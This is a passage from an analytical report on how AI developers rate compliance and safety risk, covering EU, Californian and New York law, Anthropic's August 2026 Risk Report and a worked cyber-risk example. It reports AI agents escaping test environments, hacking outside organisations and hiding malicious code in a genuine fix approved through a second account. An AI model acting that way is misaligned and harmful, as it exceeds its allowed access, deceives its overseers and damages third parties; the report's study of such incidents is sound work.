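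This is a good argument against refusing credit permanently, but a weaker one against waiting for results. Under the four tests, a developer gets some credit for a program only once it demonstrably works, not when it is announced. That gives the developer more reason to pay for the slow parts, such as helping hospitals install patches, than a rule that rewarded good intentions would.

Developers also have other reasons to support defences. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind backed mandatory DNA screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), although no published rule promised them a lower rating in return. ChinaTalk notes that DNA suppliers would bear most of the cost of screening, so this support is only modest evidence that developers are willing to invest. Stronger evidence would be a developer paying for independent tests of those suppliers and publishing the overall results,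 including bad ones, without naming the suppliers that failed.

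## Regulatory change as compliance risk and as safety risk

A change in the law belongs in two entries of a developer's risk register, and it often moves their ratings in opposite directions. The compliance entry covers what the company could lose by breaking the law, including fines, legal costs and orders to withdraw a model. The safety entry covers the harm that AI models, whoever makes them, could do to other people. For example, a law that requires safeguards from every AI developer could reduce the safety risk by making catastrophes less likely, but it would increase the compliance risk by giving governments a new reason to fine developers.

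| Change in the law | Compliance entry | Safety entry |
|---|---|---|
| A stricter law takes effect | Rises, because the company has more duties it could break | Falls, if developers respond with better safeguards |
| A government repeals, weakens or delays a law | Falls | Rises, if developers drop safeguards or put off adding them |
| A law adds paperwork but no safeguards | Rises | Hardly changes |

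In an earlier example, four of five equally popular developers blocked 95% of dangerous requests and the fifth blocked only 20%, so 20% of all dangerous requests got through. Suppose a new law requires every developer to block at least 90%. If the fifth developer complies by blocking 90%, the share getting through falls to 6%. The other four haven't changed anything, but a regulator can now fine them if they block less than 90%. If a later government repeals the law and the fifth developer goes back to blocking only 20%, the share getting through rises to 20% again and the other four no longer risk a fine under that law.

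The compliance entry changes on the day a law applies, but the safety entry should change only once developers act on it. The law also has to cover the right developers. California, for example, can't add filters to the copies of Kimi K3 that people already run on their own computers.

Banks can count fines together with their other operational losses, because they all cost the bank money. An AI developer can't so easily combine fines with the harm from a catastrophe, since most of that harm would fall on other people.

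### The largest fines for a $50 billion company

Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, that is $1.5 billion.

California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for them, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). California would have to prove 1,500 violations to reach the European maximum. New York's RAISE Act will allow penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

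The AI Act's highest fines are for banned uses of AI. Since 2 December 2026, the banned uses have included generating intimate images of people without their consent, which can bring a fine of up to 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

| Breach | Maximum fine | Time the company takes to earn that much revenue |
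|---|---|---|
| EU ban on generating intimate images without consent | $3.5 billion | 26 days |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | $1.5 billion | 11 days |
| RAISE Act, each later violation | $3 million | 32 minutes |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 11 minutes |
| SB 53, each violation | $1 million | 11 minutes |

A company that ranked its risks by expected fine would prioritize the wrong ones. Suppose it sees a 5% chance of giving the Commission an incomplete answer, which would probably bring a $50 million fine. It also sees a 1% chance of skipping a biological test that its published framework requires, for which California could fine it $1 million. The expected fines are $2.5 million and $10,000, so the incomplete answer looks 250 times as important, although the skipped test could have revealed that the model helps people make a weapon. Skipping the test might also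 break EU law, but then the ranking would depend on where the company sells the model instead of what the model can do.

The maximum fines are no better as a guide to danger. Fake intimate images do serious harm to real people, and the maximum fine for them is more than twice that for a model that could help start a pandemic, but this doesn't make them twice as dangerous. Ranking dangers by expected fine would also put those that no law covers last, because their expected fine is zero.

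Besides imposing fines, the Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, which could cost far more than $1.5 billion.

### European enforcement since August 2026

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, get access to a model for testing, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. The Commission says it still prefers informal talks with companies but may use these powers when talks are not enough.

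The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies whose models could cause very large-scale harm received extra questions. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported that by mid-October the Commission had not found a breach or imposed a penalty.

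These requests raise the compliance entry for both companies, partly because a misleading answer is itself an offence with the same 3% maximum penalty. The July attack on Hugging Face was a reason to raise the safety entry, because it showed that agents could escape from a test environment, but the requests are not. The safety entry could fall if the requests lead developers to make their test environments more secure and an independent party confirms the improvement.

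Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says the Act applies once a model gets out of testing and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. If a court ruled that the exemption applied, OpenAI would probably face little legal risk under the Act for this incident, but an agent that can break out of its test environment would be just as dangerous. The safety risk might even rise, since developers would have less legal reason to secure their tests.

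The Omnibus, a set of amendments to EU digital laws, mainly affects the compliance entry. It postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems inside regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers that sell these systems have more time before they risk a fine. The delay also removes some protection for people harmed by a badly designed hiring system, so a register that covers such harms should show a higher risk for them. But according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the delay doesn't directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, so it isn't a reason to raise the ratings for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

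Older models have a separate grace period. According to PPC Land, the AI Office can't enforce the rules until August 2027 for models that were on the European market before August 2025, which would include Anthropic's Opus 4. This keeps the compliance-risk entry lower for another year but probably makes little difference to safety, because newer and more capable models are already covered.

How much the Act reduces the danger also depends on the people who enforce it. The EU launched an enforcement team of 38 in July, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026). Lawfare cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A developer that gives the Act full credit in its safety entry assumes that a small team can check the work of several very large companies.

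### State laws in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. The maximum fine for a violation is $1 million, a thousandth of that damage threshold.

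An earlier Californian bill was much tougher than SB 53. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it would have required yearly independent audits and incident reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53. It would also have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation. For a model with $1 billion in computing costs, the penalty could have reached $100 million.

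Legislators also weakened SB 53 before passing it. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. This reduced the compliance risk but probably had little effect on safety, because a company with a turnover of $50 billion would hardly notice either sum. Another change meant that developers must report some categories of incident only if they cause harm. That matters more for safety, since a near miss can still reveal a dangerous fault to the authorities. Legislators also dropped a requirement for developers to publish risk assessments of models that they use only internally. Developers instead send summaries to the state's emergency services office, which keeps them confidential.

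New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in its final version in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, the same threshold as in California's SB 53, so a smaller company with an equally dangerous model avoids the heaviest duties in both states. A developer should add New York's penalties to its compliance entry from January. It has less reason to change its safety entry, because many of the same companies already have similar duties in California.

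That could change if New York makes more detailed rules. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the Act lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules. If the office required a specific safeguard that some developers lack, the safety entry could fall once those developers had introduced it.

### Federal preemption and the White House Accord

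In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already preempt, or override, some of them. None of these measures is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the agency has the power to preempt state law. Unless a court or Congress overrides SB 53 or the RAISE Act, a developer should keep both laws in its compliance entry at full weight.

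The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The original July 2026 version would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). One of the bill's two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, is now rewriting it to preserve stricter state laws. According to a report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits where AI systems help build their successors. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but the bill could still fail or face a presidential veto.

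The original bill would reduce a developer's exposure to state penalties, but it could make the world safer or less safe, depending on whether its duties were stronger than those it displaced. The rewritten bill would probably raise the compliance risk entry and could lower the safety risk entry. A developer should not change either entry before a bill becomes law, but it can prepare for both outcomes.

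Companies have a reasonable case for a single standard. Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, said on a panel in December that conflicting state rules are especially costly for small businesses. A national law that kept the strongest state protections could reduce compliance risk without increasing safety risk. On the same panel, Doug Fiefia, a Republican lawmaker from Utah, objected to a proposed three-year limit on state action, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

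Fiefia's own bill would have required public safety plans and incident reports from large developers in Utah. It failed in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. Its failure should have left both entries unchanged, unless a developer had already assumed the bill would pass.

The White House Accord is voluntary, so it adds little compliance risk. It could reduce safety risk if the promised audits take place and the companies fix the problems auditors find.

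### How companies separate the two

Anthropic addresses safety risk and compliance risk in separate documents. Its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy covers the catastrophic risks it considers most important, while its compliance frameworks cover legal requirements that go beyond or differ from that policy.

Keeping a developer's safety policy separate from its legal compliance document is useful because the two can define "catastrophic risk" differently. Anthropic's policy uses the term for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. An accident that killed 60 people would be far less severe than that, but it would pass California's threshold of 50. If Anthropic adopted the legal definition in its policy, a change in Californian law could change which dangers the policy covers. However, with separate documents, outsiders have to work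 out which promises are legally binding. OpenAI keeps the two closer together by basing its legal compliance on its Preparedness Framework.

American securities rules require listed companies to disclose the main risks to their business, and large technology companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet include AI regulation among these risk factors. These disclosures cover costs to shareholders, such as fines, lawsuits and delayed products, so they are much closer to a compliance entry than to a safety entry. For shareholders, the repeal of a safety law could remove a risk even if it made a catastrophe more likely. An analyst who wants to know how dangerous a company's models are will learn little from this part of its annual report.

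### Compliance as a proxy for safety

A sceptic could argue that regulatory change needs only a compliance entry, not a separate safety entry. Nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe with any confidence, but an auditor can check whether a company has obeyed the law. Legislators, unlike developers, also don't profit from a low risk rating. On this view, compliance is the best available proxy for safety, and a separate safety entry only lets the company engage in wishful thinking.

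The argument is fairly strong when the law requires the safeguards themselves. The AI Act obliges developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, so a Commission finding that a company had failed to do so would be good evidence of danger. The argument is weaker in California, where a company writes the framework it must follow. SB 53 lists subjects that the framework must cover but leaves most of the standards to the company. Most frameworks scored low in SaferAI's assessment, so a company could follow its own fully and still leave serious risks untreated.

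A confirmed breach of a safety rule should normally raise the safety-risk rating, but a clean record should lower it only slightly, and only if inspectors looked hard enough that they would have found a breach.

Compliance also fails as a proxy for safety when the law changes. If California repealed SB 53, no developer would be in breach of it, even one that then cancelled its safety tests.

### The incentive to write vaguer promises

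California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, so the developer can reduce its risk of being fined by promising less. For example, a developer could easily break the hypothetical promise "We will test for biological risks within 30 days of every major upgrade", and a prosecutor could prove the violation from the dates alone. If the promise were instead "We may conduct further tests as appropriate", it would be almost impossible to break. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation of a framework, which gives a cautious lawyer another reason to prefer the vaguer wording.

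The fine itself is probably too small to influence a large company much. With ten upgrades a year and a 10% chance of missing each deadline, the expected penalty would be at most $1 million a year. The publicity from a lawsuit over safety could cost far more. A lawsuit might also force the company to hand over internal documents.

It is hard to tell whether SB 53 has already had this effect. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases like "may consider" for important decisions, such as whether to pause development, but this practice predates the law. Anthropic's February 2026 policy introduced safety goals that the company describes as "not hard commitments", less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The timing is consistent with the law having influenced the change, but Karnofsky gives other reasons, and Anthropic had already loosened its commitments in 2024, before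 California passed the law.

When a developer makes its own commitments vaguer, the effect is similar to repealing a regulation, but on a smaller scale. The compliance entry in its risk register falls, while the safety entry may rise because staff no longer have a clear standard to meet and outsiders can't tell whether the company has met it. The developer can avoid part of this damage by keeping exact key control indicators in its internal register, even if its lawyers prefer softer wording in public, though the public still couldn't check them.

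In California, a company that promises little and keeps its word is safer from prosecution than one that promises a great deal and falls slightly short, even if the second company's models are better protected. Legislators could weaken this incentive to promise little by setting minimum standards themselves, so that a company gains nothing by leaving them out of its framework. The AI Act partly rewards firm promises, because the Commission must take commitments under its codes of practice into account when it sets a fine.

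## Turning several external indicators into one rating

In a single quarter, a developer might see a better open-weight model, a new hostile group, faster patching and a delayed law, and have to decide how together they affect its risk rating. Anthropic's Risk Report of 14 August 2026 is the most detailed public example of a developer revising its ratings. The 186-page report covers the period up to 15 July and some later events.

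### How Anthropic revised its ratings

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, counts four threats with separate ratings, two of which got worse.

| Threat | Rating in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Misaligned models doing serious harm from inside an organisation | Raised from "very low" to "low" |
| AI automating research and development | "Low", with less confidence than before |
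| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | "Low", with February's rating also corrected from "very low" |
| New types of chemical or biological weapon | "Low", with substantial uncertainty |

The main reason for the first increase was AISI's finding that models had acted against real targets in ten of 122 runs of a hacking challenge. AISI ran the challenge between 25 and 28 July, using several models with internet access and with the normal safeguards switched off. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent hid malicious code in a genuine fix for an open-source program, then used a second account to approve the change.

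Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts and thought its own arguments probably still supported "very low", but it raised the rating because it had become less certain. This is a good precedent for acting on a credible outside warning before confirming every detail, but it makes the published rating more cautious than Anthropic's own estimate.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that the arguments ever supported an overall risk rating of "very low". Anthropic divides misalignment risk into several parts and rates one of them, misalignment that somebody deliberately builds into a model, as "low", so the overall risk must be at least "low". Mowshowitz is inclined to call it "medium", but he knows of no strict definition that separates the levels.

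A word like "low" can cover a wide range of probabilities. Mowshowitz reports Anthropic's figures for new biological weapons: each threat actor has a 1 to 10% chance of trying to develop one, each attempt has a 1 to 10% chance of success, and a successful weapon has a 5 to 20% chance of being used in a decade. These multiply to between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per actor, a 400-fold range. For ten such actors, the range is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, which matches the lowest and highest totals he quotes.

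The correction to February's rating had a different cause. For eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic ran no blocking biological filters on conversations between its models and outside contractors. The Next Web puts the number of exchanges at 133 million (*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*), and the security blog puts the number of contractors at about 50,000. The same setting stopped the system from recording suspicious requests, so the logs would have shown few signs of misuse even if it had occurred. A later search of the stored conversations found no worrying misuse, but February's "very low" rating had relied on a safeguard that was partly switched off.

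Anthropic was also slow to notice that its models had hacked outside organisations during tests. According to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar, the earliest incident happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began to review its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. OpenAI's disclosure was therefore an external indicator of a problem that Anthropic's own monitoring had not caught.

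METR (2026) found a smaller error of the same kind when it reviewed February's section on automated research. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about their use of models and, in its summary, counted one missing answer as negative. A single answer may not have changed the result, but a rating procedure should never count missing data as evidence of low risk.

### What the August report did with rivals

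Mowshowitz notes with approval that the August report covers both the absolute risk from Anthropic's models and the marginal risk they add to that from other developers' models. Anthropic attributed the two increases to security incidents and a failed safeguard, not to a comparison with rivals. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents also made Anthropic less confident that severe misalignment would be easy to spot. Anthropic treated a competitor's failure as a warning about its own models, much as banks under Basel II learned from losses at other banks.

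Anthropic's policy defines marginal risk analysis differently, as an argument that its systems' risks are "relatively lower" in view of the risks other AI systems unavoidably pose. Under that definition, a comparison with rivals can only reduce the apparent danger. A full analysis would also count the ways a rival's model increases the danger, such as attackers using the two models together.

There is no sign that Anthropic relaxed its precautions because of a rival. It kept Mythos 5 invitation-only, although the security blog describes freely available models such as GLM-5.3 as equally capable. That claim is doubtful, because Barry's hacking index puts GLM-5.3 level with closed models 6 to 7 months older.

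The August report has two limitations as a template for using external indicators. First, it doesn't rate hacking separately, even though hacking caused the main change, so there is no cyber rating to adjust when patching gets faster or a new criminal group appears. Second, the policy requires an extra analysis between regular reports only when Anthropic has a significantly more capable or riskier model, so Anthropic can leave a sudden change outside the company until the next regular report, which may be six months away.

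### Rating environment, threat source and capability together

The Chinese research institute Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025 that considers outside conditions from the start. It analyses each risk by the deployment environment, the source of the threat and the capability that makes the harm possible. It then places models in a green zone for routine use, a yellow zone that calls for stronger safeguards and controlled release, or a red zone that calls for suspending development or release.

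The three factors multiply within a single path to harm, as in the five-factor formula, but the risks from separate paths add up. If criminals could cause a disaster with the developer's model and spies could cause one with an open-weight model, the total risk includes both.

A single colour can't show whether the danger comes from the developer's own model or someone else's, so the developer needs separate absolute and marginal ratings.

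### A proposed procedure

The following procedure is a proposal based on the evidence in this and earlier sections. No developer is known to use it.

1. Rate absolute and marginal risk separately, and define each level with numbers.
2. Decide in advance which rating each indicator may change, and in which direction.
3. Raise a rating as soon as there is a credible warning. A warning is credible if a public body, an incident responder or the developer's own testers have direct evidence.
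4. Lower a rating only after two consecutive quarters of evidence that somebody outside the company has checked. For the absolute rating, this must include data on real incidents as well as tests.
5. Let the absolute rating set the minimum safeguards. Use the marginal rating only to choose between further measures.
6. Give every indicator an owner, a source, a threshold and a review date.

Developers can define thresholds for outside events. According to the security blog, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker obtains about 10,000 or more transcripts and those transcripts improve a model's results on tests in high-risk areas such as hacking and biology.

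The table applies the second rule to misuse risks.

| Change outside the company | Absolute rating | Marginal rating |
|---|---|---|
| An open-weight model gets closer to parity | Up or unchanged | Down |
| The open-weight lag grows | Unchanged | Up |
| A hostile group gets a better tool | Up | Up only if the tool is the developer's model |
| Police break up a hostile group | Down, but only to the level before the group appeared | Down if the group used the developer's model |
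| Attackers switch from the developer's model to another | Up or unchanged | Down |
| A societal defence passes the four tests for credit | Down | Down |
| A societal defence fails | Up | Up |
| A law makes rivals add safeguards | Down, once they have added them | Up |
| A government delays such a law | Up if rivals drop or postpone safeguards | Down if they do |

A longer lag doesn't lower the absolute rating, because the open-weight models already published are still available. Better safeguards at rival companies raise the marginal rating, because fewer attackers would succeed elsewhere. The higher marginal rating means that the developer's own safeguards now make more difference, not that the situation has worsened.

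Parity never lowers the absolute rating, and for accidents and loss of control it doesn't lower the marginal rating either.

### A cyber entry over four quarters

Suppose a fictional developer rates the risk of a cyberattack that causes more than $1 billion in damage. Its entry names four indicators.

| Indicator | Owner | Source | Threshold | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight lag in hacking | Head of testing | Own tests, checked against AISI's or CAISI's | Less than 5 months | Monthly |
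| State-linked attackers | Head of threat intelligence | Incident responders and the company's own bans | One group confirmed to be using a capable model | Within three days of a report |
| Patching | Head of security partnerships | Outside testers who attack a random sample of systems | Success rate changes by a third | Quarterly |
| Incident-reporting law | Head of policy | Official texts | Start date moves by more than three months | After each official change |

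The company estimates three quantities. The yearly chance of such an attack with its own model is a, the chance of one by any other means is b, and w is the share of attacks in a that would succeed anyway if its model were unavailable. Then

absolute risk ≈ a + b

marginal risk = a × (1 − w)

The sum slightly overstates the absolute risk because both kinds of attack could happen in the same year. To estimate a, the company could use the speed, scale and depth of attacks, the three aspects of uplift that Anthropic (2026) examines in its September threat report. The company calls a risk very low if it is below 0.1%, low from 0.1 to 1%, moderate from 1 to 3% and high above 3%. It uses the same limits, in percentage points, for marginal risk.

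All the figures are invented. At the start of the year, a is 1.5%, b is 0.5% and w is 20%. Absolute risk is 2.0% and marginal risk is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 points, so both ratings are moderate.

In the first quarter, a new open-weight model shortens the lag from seven months to four. The company tests the model and finds that it completes a simulated network attack more often than any earlier open-weight model. The test is needed because a lag can also shrink when closed models stop improving, which wouldn't make attackers more capable. The company raises b to 1.2% and w to 60%. Absolute risk rises to 2.7%, while marginal risk falls to 0.6 points. The marginal rating stays moderate because lowering it requires a second quarter of evidence and an outside check. The company keeps its safeguards and gives software makers access to its next model three months earlier than planned, since they will have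 three months less after its release before open-weight models catch up.

In the second quarter, incident responders find the open-weight model on the servers of a state-linked group that used to work through stolen accounts with the company. The company lowers *a* to 1.3% because the group has left, but raises *b* to 2.7% because nobody can now ban the group or watch its requests. Absolute risk reaches 4.0%, and its rating rises to high immediately. The marginal rating falls to low because a public institute has confirmed the open-weight model's abilities and the company's estimate of marginal risk has stayed below 1 point for a second quarter.

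Suppose a manager now suggests weakening the filters so that they stop 80% of dangerous requests instead of 95%. Four times as many requests would get through, so a would rise from 1.3% to 5.2%. Since 60% of the additional attacks would have happened anyway, absolute risk would increase by 3.9 × 0.4 ≈ 1.6 percentage points. The low marginal rating applies to the model with its filters in place, so it isn't evidence that removing them would be harmless.

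The company decides to strengthen the filters so that they stop 99%. This would reduce a to 0.26% and absolute risk by about 0.4 points, to 3.6%. Better filters alone can't bring the rating back to moderate, so the company also pays for help with patching in hospitals. The new filters won't be ready until the following year, so the remaining figures exclude them.

**Third quarter.** Outside testers break into 15% of a random sample of systems, compared with 30% a year earlier, even though they now have a better model. The company halves both a and b. This is somewhat generous, since real attackers look for the systems that are slowest to install patches. Absolute risk falls to 2.0% and marginal risk to 0.26 points. One good quarter isn't enough to lower the absolute rating, so the company keeps its safeguards, continues with its plan for stronger filters and books a second test.

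In the fourth quarter, the government postpones for a year a law requiring companies to report serious intrusions. The compliance entry falls, but a, b and w don't change because no developer has altered its safeguards. The second test is as good as the first. However, the company had expected the new reports to show whether real attacks had also become rarer, and that evidence won't arrive. The absolute rating stays high. The company keeps the safeguards and tells the owner of the patching indicator to find a substitute for the reports, such as insurance claims, within three months.

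| End of quarter | Absolute risk | Absolute rating | Marginal risk | Marginal rating | Safeguard decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of year | 2.0% | Moderate | 1.2 points | Moderate | Filters stop 95% |
| First | 2.7% | Moderate | 0.6 points | Moderate | Keep filters, give defenders earlier access |
| Second | 4.0% | High | 0.52 points | Low | Order stronger filters, pay for patching |
| Third | 2.0% | High | 0.26 points | Low | No relaxation, repeat the test |
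| Fourth | 2.0% | High | 0.26 points | Low | No relaxation, find incident data |

A company that tracked only marginal risk would not have rated any quarter of the year as bad, even though the chance of a disaster doubled in the first six months.

### Weaknesses of the procedure

Several indicators can reflect the same event. The state-linked group adopted the open-weight model partly because the model had improved, so the first quarter's estimate may already have included some of the risk from the group. If the company had allowed 0.3 percentage points for such groups in the first quarter, b in the second quarter should be 2.4% instead of 2.7%, and absolute risk 3.7% instead of 4.0%. Re-estimating a, b and w each quarter, and noting which attackers each figure covers, is safer than adding points each time an indicator crosses its threshold.

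Warnings can also share the same evidence. In the earlier example of weak monitoring, one alarm raised the probability of a hostile group from 30% to 63%. A second, independent alarm would raise it to 87%, but a second news story about the same discovery should leave it at 63%. The owner of each indicator can reduce double counting by tracing reports to their original source. Some will remain, because experts often read the same reports before making their estimates, and major attacks are too rare to show how strongly the indicators are correlated.

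Ratings that rise easily and fall slowly may also end up permanently high, and staff will then ignore them. In the example, absolute risk ends the year where it started, but the rating is one level higher. A developer can partly address this by publishing the estimate beside the rating, so that readers can see how much of the rating reflects caution. It should also distinguish lowering a rating because risk has fallen from correcting a mistaken increase. If investigators had found that the state-linked group never used the open-weight model, the company could have reversed that increase immediately.

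The requirement for incident data also needs an exception. If the data remain unavailable for a year, an outside reviewer could decide whether repeated tests are enough, much as supervisors use their judgement when the guide for the countercyclical buffer gives a poor signal. Even so, absolute ratings may stay high for long periods if open-weight models keep improving faster than defences. Those ratings would be accurate, but the company would need finer levels within "high" to show whether the danger was rising or falling.

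The hardest problem is that managers may record both ratings and then act on the lower one. The fifth rule is meant to prevent this by tying the minimum safeguards to the absolute rating. The absolute rating also has the advantage of not depending on w, which is very hard to measure. In the second quarter, weakening the filters would add 2.7 points of risk if w were 30% but only 0.4 points if it were 90%, so a manager who wanted weaker filters would have a reason to favour the higher figure.

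Anyone who proposes weaker safeguards should therefore have to calculate their effect for a range of values of w, and an outside reviewer should check the range. Board approval, which Anthropic requires when marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, would add another check. But directors also answer for the company's commercial success, and a developer that writes its own procedure can rewrite the fifth rule when it becomes expensive. Separate ratings would make such a decision easier for outsiders to see and criticise, but only someone with authority over the company could stop it.
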